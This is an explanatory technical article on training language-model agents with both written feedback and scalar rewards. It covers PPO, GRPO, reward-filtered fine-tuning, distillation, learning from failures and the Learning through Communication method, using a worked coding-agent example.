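# Training language-model agents with written feedback and scalar rewards together

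## The two kinds of feedback an agent receives

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An agent is such a model working in several steps: it writes a command, receives the result, and uses it to write the next command. Developers improve agents by letting them attempt a task many times and then adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. Some of the feedback they use is text, such as error messages, users' corrections, critiques and remarks from other agents. The rest is a scalar reward, a single number that is often 1 for success and 0 for failure.

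Most reinforcement learning updates the model's weights using only the scalar reward. A simpler method uses the reward only to select successful attempts, then fine-tunes the model on them. Since 2023, researchers have also built methods that use both written feedback and rewards to update the weights. The case for these methods is that the two kinds of feedback contain different information about the same attempt.

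### The agent's loop

At every step, the agent's prompt contains the task and everything that has happened so far. The model generates an action, typically some reasoning followed by a tool call. Ordinary software executes the call and appends the output to the prompt, and the next step begins. The attempt (also called a rollout or trajectory) ends when the agent submits its work or runs out of steps. In the simplest setting, a scoring program assigns the reward only after the attempt ends.

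A coding agent has to fix a bug. It has a semantic search tool, which finds code by meaning, and the tool's developers have recently added an argument for the number of lines to return. Frans, Rush and colleagues (2026) set up such a case at the coding-software company Cursor in *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Their starting model never used the new format, even with examples of correct use in its prompt, partly because its earlier training had not included it. Suppose the argument is mandatory and the agent leaves it out. The tool returns the error "missing required argument `num_lines`". The agent repeats the call, gets the same error, gives up on searching and edits the wrong file. Its code then fails the hidden tests, and it receives a reward of 0.

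In the notation of reinforcement learning, the state $s$ is everything in the prompt and the action $a$ is the whole tool call. The model, seen as a probability distribution over actions, is the policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Since the model writes an action token by token, the probability of the action is a product:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s, y_{<t})$$

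Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the action and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The probability of a whole attempt is the product of these action probabilities over all the steps, multiplied by the probability of each tool output. The model's weights don't affect what the tool returns, so the tool-output probabilities drop out of the update. *CriticSearch* (2025), a method for training search agents, follows the usual practice of masking the search engine's results, so that gradients pass only through the reasoning, queries and answers that the model wrote. The error message in the example still affects what the agent writes next, but ordinary reward training doesn't teach the model to predict it.

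### Evaluative and directive content

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains agents on the replies they get during use. A reply can contain evaluative content, which indicates how good an action was, and directive content, which indicates how the action should change. The paper's example of directive content is a user's remark, "you should have checked the file first".

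The missing-argument error both marks the call as a failure and identifies the repair. The reward of 0 is purely evaluative and covers the whole attempt, so it doesn't distinguish the bad search call from the edit to the wrong file, or from the steps that were fine. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a binary reward as a single bit of information per attempt. One bit is the most that a pass-or-fail result can carry. For an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, the result carries about 0.29 bits on average, because failure is nearly always the expected outcome.

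Written feedback is not always directive. A user who writes "thanks, looks good" has given a score in words. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, includes a similar example from a judge, a language model that scores or criticises attempts, whose critique reads "The score of this response is 3 out of 5". Wang and colleagues therefore ask their judge two questions about each reply. The judge votes +1, −1 or 0 on the preceding action several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward for each scored turn. If it also finds a meaningful correction in the reply, as it does for only some turns, it condenses the correction into a short hint.

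Older textbooks divide feedback slightly differently. The lecture slides *Evaluative Feedback Week #2* contrast evaluative feedback, which depends entirely on the action taken, with instructive feedback, which gives the correct action whatever the learner did and is the basis of supervised learning. Directive text falls somewhere between the two. The error message responds to a particular call, as a reward does, but it also narrows down the right call, as a worked example would, without giving a solution to the task.

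The error message also concerns only the form of one call, while the reward depends on whether the final code passes the tests. An agent could add `num_lines` on its second try and still get the fix wrong, or pass the tests without searching at all. Correcting every problem described in the text does not guarantee a reward, which is one reason to keep the scalar reward even where good written feedback is plentiful.

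### Two senses of "linguistic feedback"

Papers in this field use the term written feedback for two different things. *Adapting LLM Agents with Universal Feedback in Communication* (2023), which introduced the training framework Learning through Communication, uses it for the text of the agent's exchanges with an environment, other agents or a teacher as it works. This text is stored as one long sequence of tokens alongside the rewards. Song and colleagues use the term for a critique of an attempt. In their formal setting, a human or machine feedback provider receives the prompt and the model's output and returns a text about them.

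The missing-argument error is interaction text because it appears in the agent's prompt as soon as the call fails. A reviewer's note written afterwards ("you left out `num_lines`, so you never found the function that needed fixing") is a critique. The distinction is not always clear. When a program crashes as a grader runs it, the crash report works as a critique, and *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) groups runtime errors and judges' evaluations together as "rich feedback".

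The distinction matters because, as Song and colleagues point out, the output of code execution is usually available when the finished agent is at work, while most human feedback is not. An agent can therefore learn to respond to error messages, but a critique that exists only during training is useful later only if its content is stored in the weights. Even with error messages, an agent that merely reacts well still makes one failed call in every new task. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), draws the same distinction based on when the text is used. Text that the agent reads during a task redirects that one episode and leaves the model unchanged, whereas text used in training affects everything the model does afterwards.

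### The updates

The simplest update is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of given example texts. With $x$ a prompt, $y$ the example that should follow it and $D$ the collection of examples, the loss to minimise is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum, so every token of every example pulls on the weights.

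A policy gradient starts from attempts that the model itself has sampled and multiplies the same pull by a number. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the usual estimate as

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat A\big]$$

The factor $\hat A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the action or attempt scored than a reference level called the baseline. The update makes the sampled text more likely when the advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. Fine-tuning on examples has no equivalent of the negative case.

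PPO, the algorithm that Schulman and colleagues proposed, adds a brake. It lets the trainer take several steps on the same batch of attempts, and for that it tracks the ratio $\rho$ between the current probability of an action and its probability when the model sampled it. It then maximises

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\min\big(\rho \hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)\big]$$

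With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a good action more likely stops increasing PPO's objective once the action is 20% more likely than under the previous policy. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, this version averaged 0.82, and the version without such a limit averaged −0.39. PPO's baseline comes from a second learned function, which estimates the expected reward from each state.

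GRPO does without that second function. It samples a group of attempts at the same task and uses their average reward as the baseline, which, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, saves the memory that a value model would occupy. The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, with 16 answers per question. The advantage of attempt $i$, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) defines it, is

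$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $G$ is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation.

The remaining tool compares whole distributions. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_c P(c)\,\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and its value depends on which one comes first. Suppose the agent assigns 98% probability to a closing bracket and 2% to a comma, which would introduce the argument, at the point in the search call where `num_lines` belongs. A model that follows the new format assigns them 10% and 90%. The divergence is then 2.16 with the agent's distribution as $P$ and 3.20 with the other model's distribution as $P$. DeepSeek's version of GRPO includes a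 KL penalty that keeps the policy near a reference model.

Distillation uses the same quantity to train a student model toward a teacher $\pi_T$. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, argued for doing this on texts that the student writes, because a student that trains only on a fixed set of texts later finds itself in the middle of mistakes it has never seen corrected. A common form of the loss is

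$$L_{\text{distil}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The student generates all of $y$, and the teacher's next-token probabilities at each position serve as the target. To save memory, *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for only the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position. With or without this restriction, the signal is much denser than a reward because every token has its own target.

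### One group of eight attempts

Let the coding agent attempt the bug eight times, with reward 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. If one attempt succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.331. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331, about +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125/0.331, about −0.38. (Software that computes the standard deviation with 7 in the denominator instead of 8 arrives at +2.47 and −0.35.) For an agent whose chance of success is 5% per attempt, groups of eight turn out like this:

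| Successes in 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Share of groups at a 5% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 66% |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 28% |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 5% |
| 3 or more | +1.29 or less | −0.77 or lower, 0 if all succeed | under 1% |

Even in the useful groups, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of an attempt, as Hübotter and colleagues stress. If the one successful attempt opened with a pointless directory listing, the listing gets the same +2.65 as the fix. If a failed attempt called the search tool correctly and then broke something else, the correct call still gets −0.38. Only averaging over many groups can separate the steps that mattered from the rest.

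Two groups in three are all failures. In these groups every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the KL penalty is then the only source of gradient. Song and colleagues give the probability that all rewards in a group are equal as $p^N + (1-p)^N$, for $N$ attempts that each succeed with probability $p$. They derive it for attempts that the model has revised after a critique, but the arithmetic is the same for first attempts. The first term covers groups in which every attempt succeeds. Their rewards also contribute nothing, though the agent has less left to learn on those tasks.

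A trainer can partly work around dead groups, in which every attempt gets the same reward. *Rewarding the Unlikely* collects attempts with nonzero advantage in a buffer and updates only once the buffer is full. Every update then uses a full batch of useful attempts, but the attempts on hopeless tasks are still wasted. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 lowers the share of dead groups at a 5% success rate to 19%, but requires four times as many attempts. Neither measure helps when the success rate is zero. Frans and colleagues rewarded a coding agent for seven habits of style, such as including a markdown table in its reports, and trained it with GRPO for 200 steps in groups of 32. Three of the seven habits still scored 0.00 at the end.

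In an all-failure group from the running example, each transcript may well contain the words "missing required argument `num_lines`". The reward calculation discards them.

### Where text can enter an update

For that sentence to change the weights, a method has to include it in one of the formulas above. The most direct way is to use transcripts in the fine-tuning loss as examples for the model to imitate. The model can also read an attempt and train on predicting the critique that followed, so that a failed attempt with zero advantage still produces a gradient. A third option is to use the text to produce better attempts. Given the error message, the same model writes a revision that uses `num_lines`, and training then raises the probability of that revision under the original prompt, which doesn't contain the message. Song and colleagues develop both the prediction and revision methods.

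Hübotter and colleagues leave the attempt unchanged and use the same model as a token-level teacher, a method called self-distillation. They add the written feedback to the model's prompt and use its next-token probabilities as $\pi_T$ in the distillation loss. If the model interprets the feedback correctly, its probabilities shift almost only at the closing bracket that came too early. The method depends on the model's ability to use feedback in its prompt.

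Finally, a judge can read the text and return a score that serves as the reward. Tayal and colleagues order training methods by how much of the written feedback they keep, from conditioning on the full critique to using a single scalar. They warn that a model conditioned on full critiques may learn to follow ones that are wrong. With a scalar, the critique's directions for improvement are lost before the update begins, though scoring each step separately at least preserves where the problem occurred.

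## Using the reward only to select training data

The simplest way to train on rewards is to use them as a filter. The model attempts each task several times, a program drops the attempts whose reward falls below a threshold, and the developers fine-tune the model on the text of the remaining attempts. They then repeat this with the updated model. The technique is called reward filtering, rejection sampling or reinforced fine-tuning. *Adapting LLM Agents with Universal Feedback in Communication* begins by criticizing existing methods for using the reward only to filter training data in games with plenty of dialogue and a clear winner.

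### The pipeline

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard version called RAFT. For each task in a batch, the current model writes several attempts. The trainer scores them, keeps those with the highest reward (normally 1), and fine-tunes the model on them.

If the coding agent makes eight attempts at each of 1,000 bugs and succeeds 5% of the time, it produces about 400 successful transcripts. These cover only about 337 of the bugs, because all eight attempts fail on the other two-thirds. The model trains on the 400 transcripts, with the tool outputs masked. The other 7,600 transcripts, including any error messages in them, go unused.

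Using the reward only to select training data is an older idea than language-model agents. *BRiTE* (2025) lists examples starting with work from 2021 and connects the idea with expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between guessing hidden quantities and refitting a model to the guesses. Here, the hidden quantity is the reasoning that leads to a correct answer. STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) sampled only one answer per problem. For difficult problems, it put the correct answer in the prompt and had the model write reasoning that led to it. ReST (2023) used repeated rounds of filtering and fine-tuning.

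Developers often trained agents on successful attempts by a stronger model. In *Adapting LLM Agents with Universal Feedback in Communication*, GPT-3 and GPT-4 explored the training environments, and the researchers removed the failed attempts. The starting agent was a much smaller Llama model trained on the remaining attempts. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of search agents, describes both this practice and training on an agent's own successes as common warm-ups before reinforcement learning.

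Developers still use rewards to filter training data for new agents. *CUA-Master* (2026) trains computer-use agents on verified attempts and adds the new data to the old in each round. Each round restarts from the same base checkpoint, as in STaR, to avoid drift. Once the gains level off, the developers switch to reinforcement learning.

### What the filter computes

Let $R(\tau)$ be the reward of attempt $\tau$, either 0 or 1, and let $p(x)$ be the model's probability of success on task $x$. Then

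$$\nabla_\theta p(x) = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)\big]$$

The second step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$. The right-hand side is the plain policy gradient, and a failure contributes zero to it whether or not it stays in the batch. A fine-tuning step that sums the gradients of all fresh successes is therefore an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient, up to scale. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, likewise note that REINFORCE, the original policy-gradient algorithm, maximises the average probability of a correct answer when its weights are 0 and 1.

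This is consistent with the table of advantages for eight attempts, where each failure had a negative number because of the baseline. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta] = 0$. In the group with one success, the filter gives the success a weight of 1 and each of the seven failures a weight of 0. Subtracting the group mean changes these weights to 0.875 and −0.125. Because the mean includes the attempt's own reward, subtracting it also multiplies the expected step by 7/8, but doesn't change its direction. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes how much each task counts but not the direction of the expected gradient for a single task.

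When the attempts are fresh and the reward is 0 or 1, dropping the failures does not change the average update. The equivalence requires all of those conditions, and individual updates can still differ.

### Where filtering and the policy gradient part

An individual update can be much noisier without a baseline. Suppose half of the agent's attempts open with a directory listing that has no effect on success. The expected change in the probability of that choice is zero, so any actual change is noise. If $p$ is the success rate, the variance of this noise per attempt is proportional to $p$ under the filter and to $p(1-p)$ with the success rate as a baseline. At a 5% success rate, these are 0.05 and 0.0475, which are nearly the same. At 95%, they are 0.95 and 0.0475, so the variance is 20 times as large under the filter. The filter keeps training the model to imitate incidental habits on tasks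 it has already mastered.

Reused data changes the expected gradient as well. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from attempts that some other policy $\mu$ produced, such as an older version of the model. The average reward $J$ of the current model is then

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}R(\tau)\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[R(\tau)\log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big] + \text{const}$$

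The inequality follows from $z \ge 1 + \log z$, where $z$ is the probability ratio. Filtered fine-tuning maximises the right-hand side, which is a lower bound on the reward. The bound is tight when the model matches $\mu$ and loosens as the model moves away from $\mu$.

They illustrate the gap with a choice between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and the right lever always gives 1. The training data come from a policy that picks at random, so the successes contain two right pulls for every left pull. A model that fits these successes perfectly pulls right two-thirds of the time and gets an average reward of 5/6, whereas always pulling right would get 1. More epochs on the same data don't raise the average, but each new round of sampling, filtering and fitting doubles the odds of pulling right, to 4:1 and then 8:1, and the average reward rises to 0.90 and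 then 0.94. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the same limit for language models, which without negative examples stay close to the policy that generated the data until new data are sampled.

Taking several gradient steps on one batch causes a mild form of the same problem, because from the second step on, the attempts come from an older version of the model. The problem is more severe when the attempts come from a different model. The gradient of $\log \pi$ is $\nabla \pi / \pi$, so if the student gives a token 1% probability, the gradient of that probability is multiplied by 100. *On the Generalization of SFT* identifies a problematic implicit reward in the fine-tuning gradient and multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability, which cancels this factor. This change outperformed standard fine-tuning in the paper's tests, but *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu,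 Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that it helps in some reasoning domains and is unstable on other tasks.

A threshold also discards the differences between graded rewards. If the coding agent's reward is the share of tests passed and the cut-off is 0.5, an attempt that passes six tests in ten is treated the same as one that passes all ten, and one that passes four is discarded. Qin and Springenberg instead sampled the training data in proportion to quality. On data from the training history of a simulated walking robot, this raised the score from 58.8 with a plain filter to 66.2. On data from expert controllers, the scores were nearly identical (109.1 and 109.0), presumably because nearly all of those attempts were good.

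The last difference concerns tasks of unequal difficulty. Take 500 bugs with a 50% success rate and 500 with a 5% rate. Eight attempts at each give about 2,000 successes on the easy bugs and 200 on the hard ones, so the hard bugs make up 9% of the training data. A developer might correct this by sampling each task until it has produced a fixed number of successes. As Davis and Recht show, that changes the objective from the success probability to its logarithm:

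$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x) \,\big|\, R(\tau)=1\big] = \frac{\nabla_\theta p(x)}{p(x)} = \nabla_\theta \log p(x)$$

Each task's gradient now carries a weight of $1/p$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out the corresponding weight for a trainer that samples a fixed group and averages over whatever successes it contains. For groups of eight, the weights on $\nabla_\theta p(x)$ are:

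| How the trainer combines attempts | 5% success | 50% success | 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over all successes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over the successes in a group of 8 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| Fixed number of successes per task | 20 | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| GRPO, for large groups | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |

Filling the fixed quota takes many attempts on hard tasks, since a task with a 5% success rate needs 20 attempts per success on average. Researchers disagree about whether the extra weight helps. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm, since a flexible enough model reaches the same optimum under either objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports large practical differences. In a maze task with a million training mazes, its method did better with 4 attempts per maze than an unweighted policy gradient did with 128. However, those experiments test only the weighting,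 not the discarding of failures, because the method also subtracts the group mean, which makes failed attempts less likely.

### What no filter recovers

If every attempt in a group fails, no threshold or weighting can produce training data from it. Davis and Recht stress that a cleverer policy gradient doesn't solve this problem, because there is nothing to reinforce if neither the model nor its developers can supply a correct answer.

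In the other groups, the filter judges each attempt as a whole, much as GRPO does, so it discards the sound steps of a failed attempt. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) suggests how much useful text is lost this way. It fine-tuned one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on 19,000 reasoning traces that ended in wrong answers, and another on 19,000 traces with right answers to the same problems. The wrong-answer model beat the standard instruction-tuned version by 31.67 points on the competition problems of AIME 2024 and trailed the right-answer model by only 5–10% across benchmarks. The traces came from DeepSeek's R1, a stronger model, so much of the gain probably came from learning R1's way of working, which a trace can show even when its final answer is wrong.

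Successful attempts can contain mistakes. Suppose the one success in eight first called the search tool without `num_lines`, received the error and then repeated the call correctly. Fine-tuning on this attempt raises the probability of both the malformed call and the correction. If the malformed call lowers the success rate, attempts without it will eventually outnumber attempts with it in the filtered data. If it only wastes a step, it doesn't lower the reward, so sampling more attempts won't remove it.

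### Filters against reinforcement learning

Xiong and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model on problems from a pool of about 860,000. Each round used 1,024 problems with four answers to each, and they tuned every algorithm separately. They measured average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT to correct for taking several steps on one batch. Reinforce-Rej drops problems whose answers were all right or all wrong and uses both right and wrong answers to the rest.

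| Algorithm | Failed answers | Qwen, 7B | LLaMA, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | dropped | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | dropped | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| PPO | used | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE, rewards +1 and −1 | used | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | used in mixed groups | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | used in mixed groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |

On Qwen, plain RAFT scored 4.0 points below GRPO. RAFT++, which adds a probability ratio and clipping, recovered 3.8 of those points while still training only on successes. Most of RAFT's deficit on Qwen came from reusing each batch. Adding the ratio without clipping gave worse results than plain RAFT.

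On LLaMA, REINFORCE trained on failures as well as successes and did worse than the filter, which dropped the failures. Xiong and colleagues found that removing problems with only wrong answers brought the largest improvement, and that dividing by the standard deviation added little. The choice of baseline may explain why including failures hurt. Rewards of +1 and −1 are equivalent to rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline of 0.5 and twice the step size. On a task with a 5% success rate, a baseline of 0.5 is far too high, and for the same expected step, the noise in the update to an irrelevant choice has five times the variance it has under the filter. The filter's implicit baseline of zero is nearly right for hard tasks.

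RAFT++, which filters the training data, learned faster than GRPO for about 100 rounds, then slowed down and lost its lead as its entropy (a measure of how varied the model's choices are) collapsed. Raising PPO's upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 kept the entropy steadier and improved RAFT++ late in training, so the lack of failed samples was not the only cause of the slowdown.

Qin and Springenberg addressed the gap using a fixed dataset. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 curated reasoning traces and gave more weight to traces that had become more likely under the model, which tightens the lower bound. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 66.7%, against 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same traces, a difference of only three problems out of 30. On the 500-problem MATH benchmark, the two were nearly equal (94.8% and 94.4%). In the lever example, this weighting finds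 the best lever, but it also makes the policy collapse onto a single action, and without a cap the weights can grow uncontrollably.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics problems that the model answers in a single response. *Agent Q* (2024), which studies multi-step agents, uses filtered fine-tuning mostly as a baseline and reports that it tends to trail reinforcement learning. A long successful attempt has more room for wasted or mistaken steps, which filtering keeps in the training data, so the comparison may well be less favourable to filtering on multi-step tasks.

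### Learning from failed attempts

Average accuracy can hide a loss of variety. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, measured Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,500 problems with eight fresh attempts at each. One version learned only from successes, as a filter does, and another only from failures, whose probability the training lowered. On the MATH test set:

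| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 |

With one attempt, a model trained only on successes scores about two points lower than one trained with GRPO. Xiong and colleagues found a similarly small gap. With eight or more attempts, the model trained only on successes does worse than the model it started from.

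Zhu and colleagues explain the difference at the level of single tokens. Rewarding a success raises the probability of the sampled token and lowers that of every alternative, including others that would have worked. Penalising a failure lowers the probability of the sampled token and spreads the freed probability over the alternatives in proportion to what the model already gave them. In the search call where the agent gives 98% to the closing bracket and 2% to the comma, penalising the bracket would make the comma more likely. But the update would be small, because its size is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is about 0.02 here, compared with 0.25 for an even choice. Zhu and colleagues count this as a benefit because a wrong answer does little to weaken well-learned grammar, but it also means that bad habits the model is confident in are slow to correct.

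The result doesn't hold for every model. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the experiment on three models. Training on failures alone matched full reinforcement learning at 32 attempts only on a mathematics-tuned Qwen model. A model distilled from R1 got worse when trained on successes or failures alone and improved only when trained on both. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without reasoning when trained on successes alone, and produced garbled text when trained on failures alone. Tang and colleagues got their best validation results on the mathematics-tuned model by giving successes half the weight of failures, while Zhu and colleagues used a tenth. Neither ratio is likely to carry over to an agent that fails 95% of the time.

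Supervised fine-tuning can also include failures, provided the model doesn't simply imitate them. An early attempt for agents was "Learning From Failure" by Renxi Wang, Haonan Li and colleagues in 2024. According to *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), they kept failed trajectories and marked them with a prefix so that the model could learn from them without confusing them with successes. The choice of failures seems to matter, and *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) singles out near misses. It found a phase of training in which each additional negative example improved accuracy ten times as much as a positive one.

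A teacher model can also turn failures into training examples. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) gives a teacher the failed trajectory, its error messages and the reason for the failure. The teacher then writes new examples showing which tools to use, what inputs to give them and how to recover from an ineffective action. It must not copy the task's answer and must vary the situations, so that the student learns a procedure. For the search tool, this would produce examples of calls with `num_lines` even from a group of eight failures. The reward only identifies which transcripts need repair, while the information in the new examples comes from the transcripts' text.

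### Why developers still filter

One reason to use the reward only to select training data is stability. Fine-tuning on good examples can raise their probability no higher than 1, but a loss that pushes down the probability of bad examples can keep falling without limit, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* warns that negative trajectories can wreck a model this way. Filtering is also simple, because it uses the same loss as the model's original training and needs neither a value model nor a record of how likely each action was when the model sampled it.

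Filtered fine-tuning doesn't require the probabilities of the model that produced the attempts, so a developer can train on attempts from any source, including human demonstrations, old logs or a commercial model that doesn't reveal its probabilities. Weighting the attempts does require them. When Qin and Springenberg weighted traces from Google's Gemini, they had no access to its probabilities and had to substitute those of their own starting model. For an agent that never succeeds, outside data may be the only source of successful attempts to learn from, which is why filtered fine-tuning so often comes before reinforcement learning.

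### Language as the filter

Written feedback can instead select the training data, which the agent then learns to imitate. In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) trained agents for household tasks, simple science experiments and street navigation. A starting agent, which had learned from demonstrations, attempted some tasks, and software turned what it saw into text. GPT-4 then read the attempts and identified the productive steps. For example, if the instruction is to put a clean slice of lettuce in the fridge, taking the lettuce to the sink is productive but cooking it is not.

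Asking GPT-4 about every step of every later attempt would be slow and expensive, so Zhong and colleagues used its answers to train a small feedback model. This model predicts whether an action is productive, given the instruction and the situation. In each round, the agent acts, the feedback model picks out the productive actions, and the agent trains to imitate those and the ones from earlier rounds. The method improved on the starting agents in all three environments. In unfamiliar environments, one round of adaptation raised task completion by 3.5–12.0%. The method also worked better than having GPT-4 propose actions with the same number of output tokens, especially in the science environment, where there are many possible actions and judging one is much easier than finding a good one.

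Because the feedback model selects individual actions, it can keep useful actions from a failed attempt and drop wasted steps from a successful one. In the coding agent's all-failure groups, it could keep a sensible file inspection and reject the malformed search call. But its choices aren't checked against a task reward, so the agent will imitate any unproductive action that the model wrongly selects. Zhong and colleagues built a version that also gives an explanation for each choice, which lets people inspect the data, but the agent still trains only on the selected actions. If the agent never writes a call with `num_lines`, the feedback model has no correct call to select.

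## Learning through Communication, a joint imitation and reward loss

Learning through Communication (LTC) is a training method that combines rewards and text in one loss. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting LLM Agents Through Communication*, argued that prompting and supervised fine-tuning both leave an agent's error messages, hints and rewards unused for further training. Their revised version, *Adapting LLM Agents with Universal Feedback in Communication*, added the criticism that rewards served only as a filter. They published the paper in 2025 as *Adapting LLM Agents with Universal Communication Feedback*. The agents are Llama models, mostly with 7 billion parameters, and are far weaker than current ones. Later researchers still add a text loss to a reward loss, though they have changed which text it covers and its weight.

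### The buffer

Alongside the tokens of each attempt, LTC stores four more lists of the same length:

| List | Entry for each token |
|---|---|
| Tokens | The token itself |
| Source mask | 0 for text from the environment or the prompt, 1 for the agent's own text, 2 for text from other agents |
| Rewards | +1 or −1 at the end of the attempt, 0 everywhere else |
| Values | The model's estimate of the final reward at that point |
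| Log-probabilities | How likely the token was when the model sampled it |

A small extra layer near the top of the network produces the values and keeps them between −1 and 1, the range of the rewards. PPO needs the values for its baseline and the log-probabilities for its probability ratio.

The same format works for one agent or several. In the coding example, the search call without `num_lines` gets a mask of 1, the error message gets 0, and a remark from a second agent would get 2. The failed tests give a reward of −1. *Adapting LLM Agents with Universal Feedback in Communication* leaves out of the buffer any nonsense the agent writes and any action the software can't parse, so the loss can't discourage them. A call that reaches the tool and fails there stays in the buffer.

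### Exploring and updating

LTC alternates between two phases. In the exploration phase, copies of the current agent attempt a batch of new tasks in parallel on several GPUs. The batch size is 256 for household tasks, 512 for mathematics problems and 1,024 for search questions. Once the copies have produced enough attempts, the software merges their buffers and sends the merged buffer to every GPU. In the updating phase, the trainer samples the most recent attempts to adjust the model, so most of the training text comes from a nearly current version of the agent.

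Without fine-tuning, the Llama model couldn't follow the task instructions well enough to start this loop. LTC therefore starts from a Llama model that Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned on successful attempts by GPT-3 or GPT-4. Training only on successful attempts is the kind of filtering LTC was meant to improve on. This initial agent is also the baseline in the experiments.

### The loss

The main text of the paper defines the loss as

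$$L_{\text{LTC}} = \beta\,L_{\text{LM}} + L_{\text{reinforce}}$$

The first term, $L_{\text{LM}}$, is the ordinary next-token loss on the text of the whole attempt. It trains the model to imitate other agents and to predict what the environment returns. The second term is PPO's policy loss, plus a loss for the value estimates and a small entropy term that encourages exploration. The policy loss covers only the tokens the agent wrote. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the text loss relative to the reward loss.

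Ordinary reward training also excludes tool outputs from the policy loss. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that including them destabilises training, with large gradient spikes when the environment emits unexpected text. The next-token loss can include tool outputs because a model can learn to predict text it didn't write.

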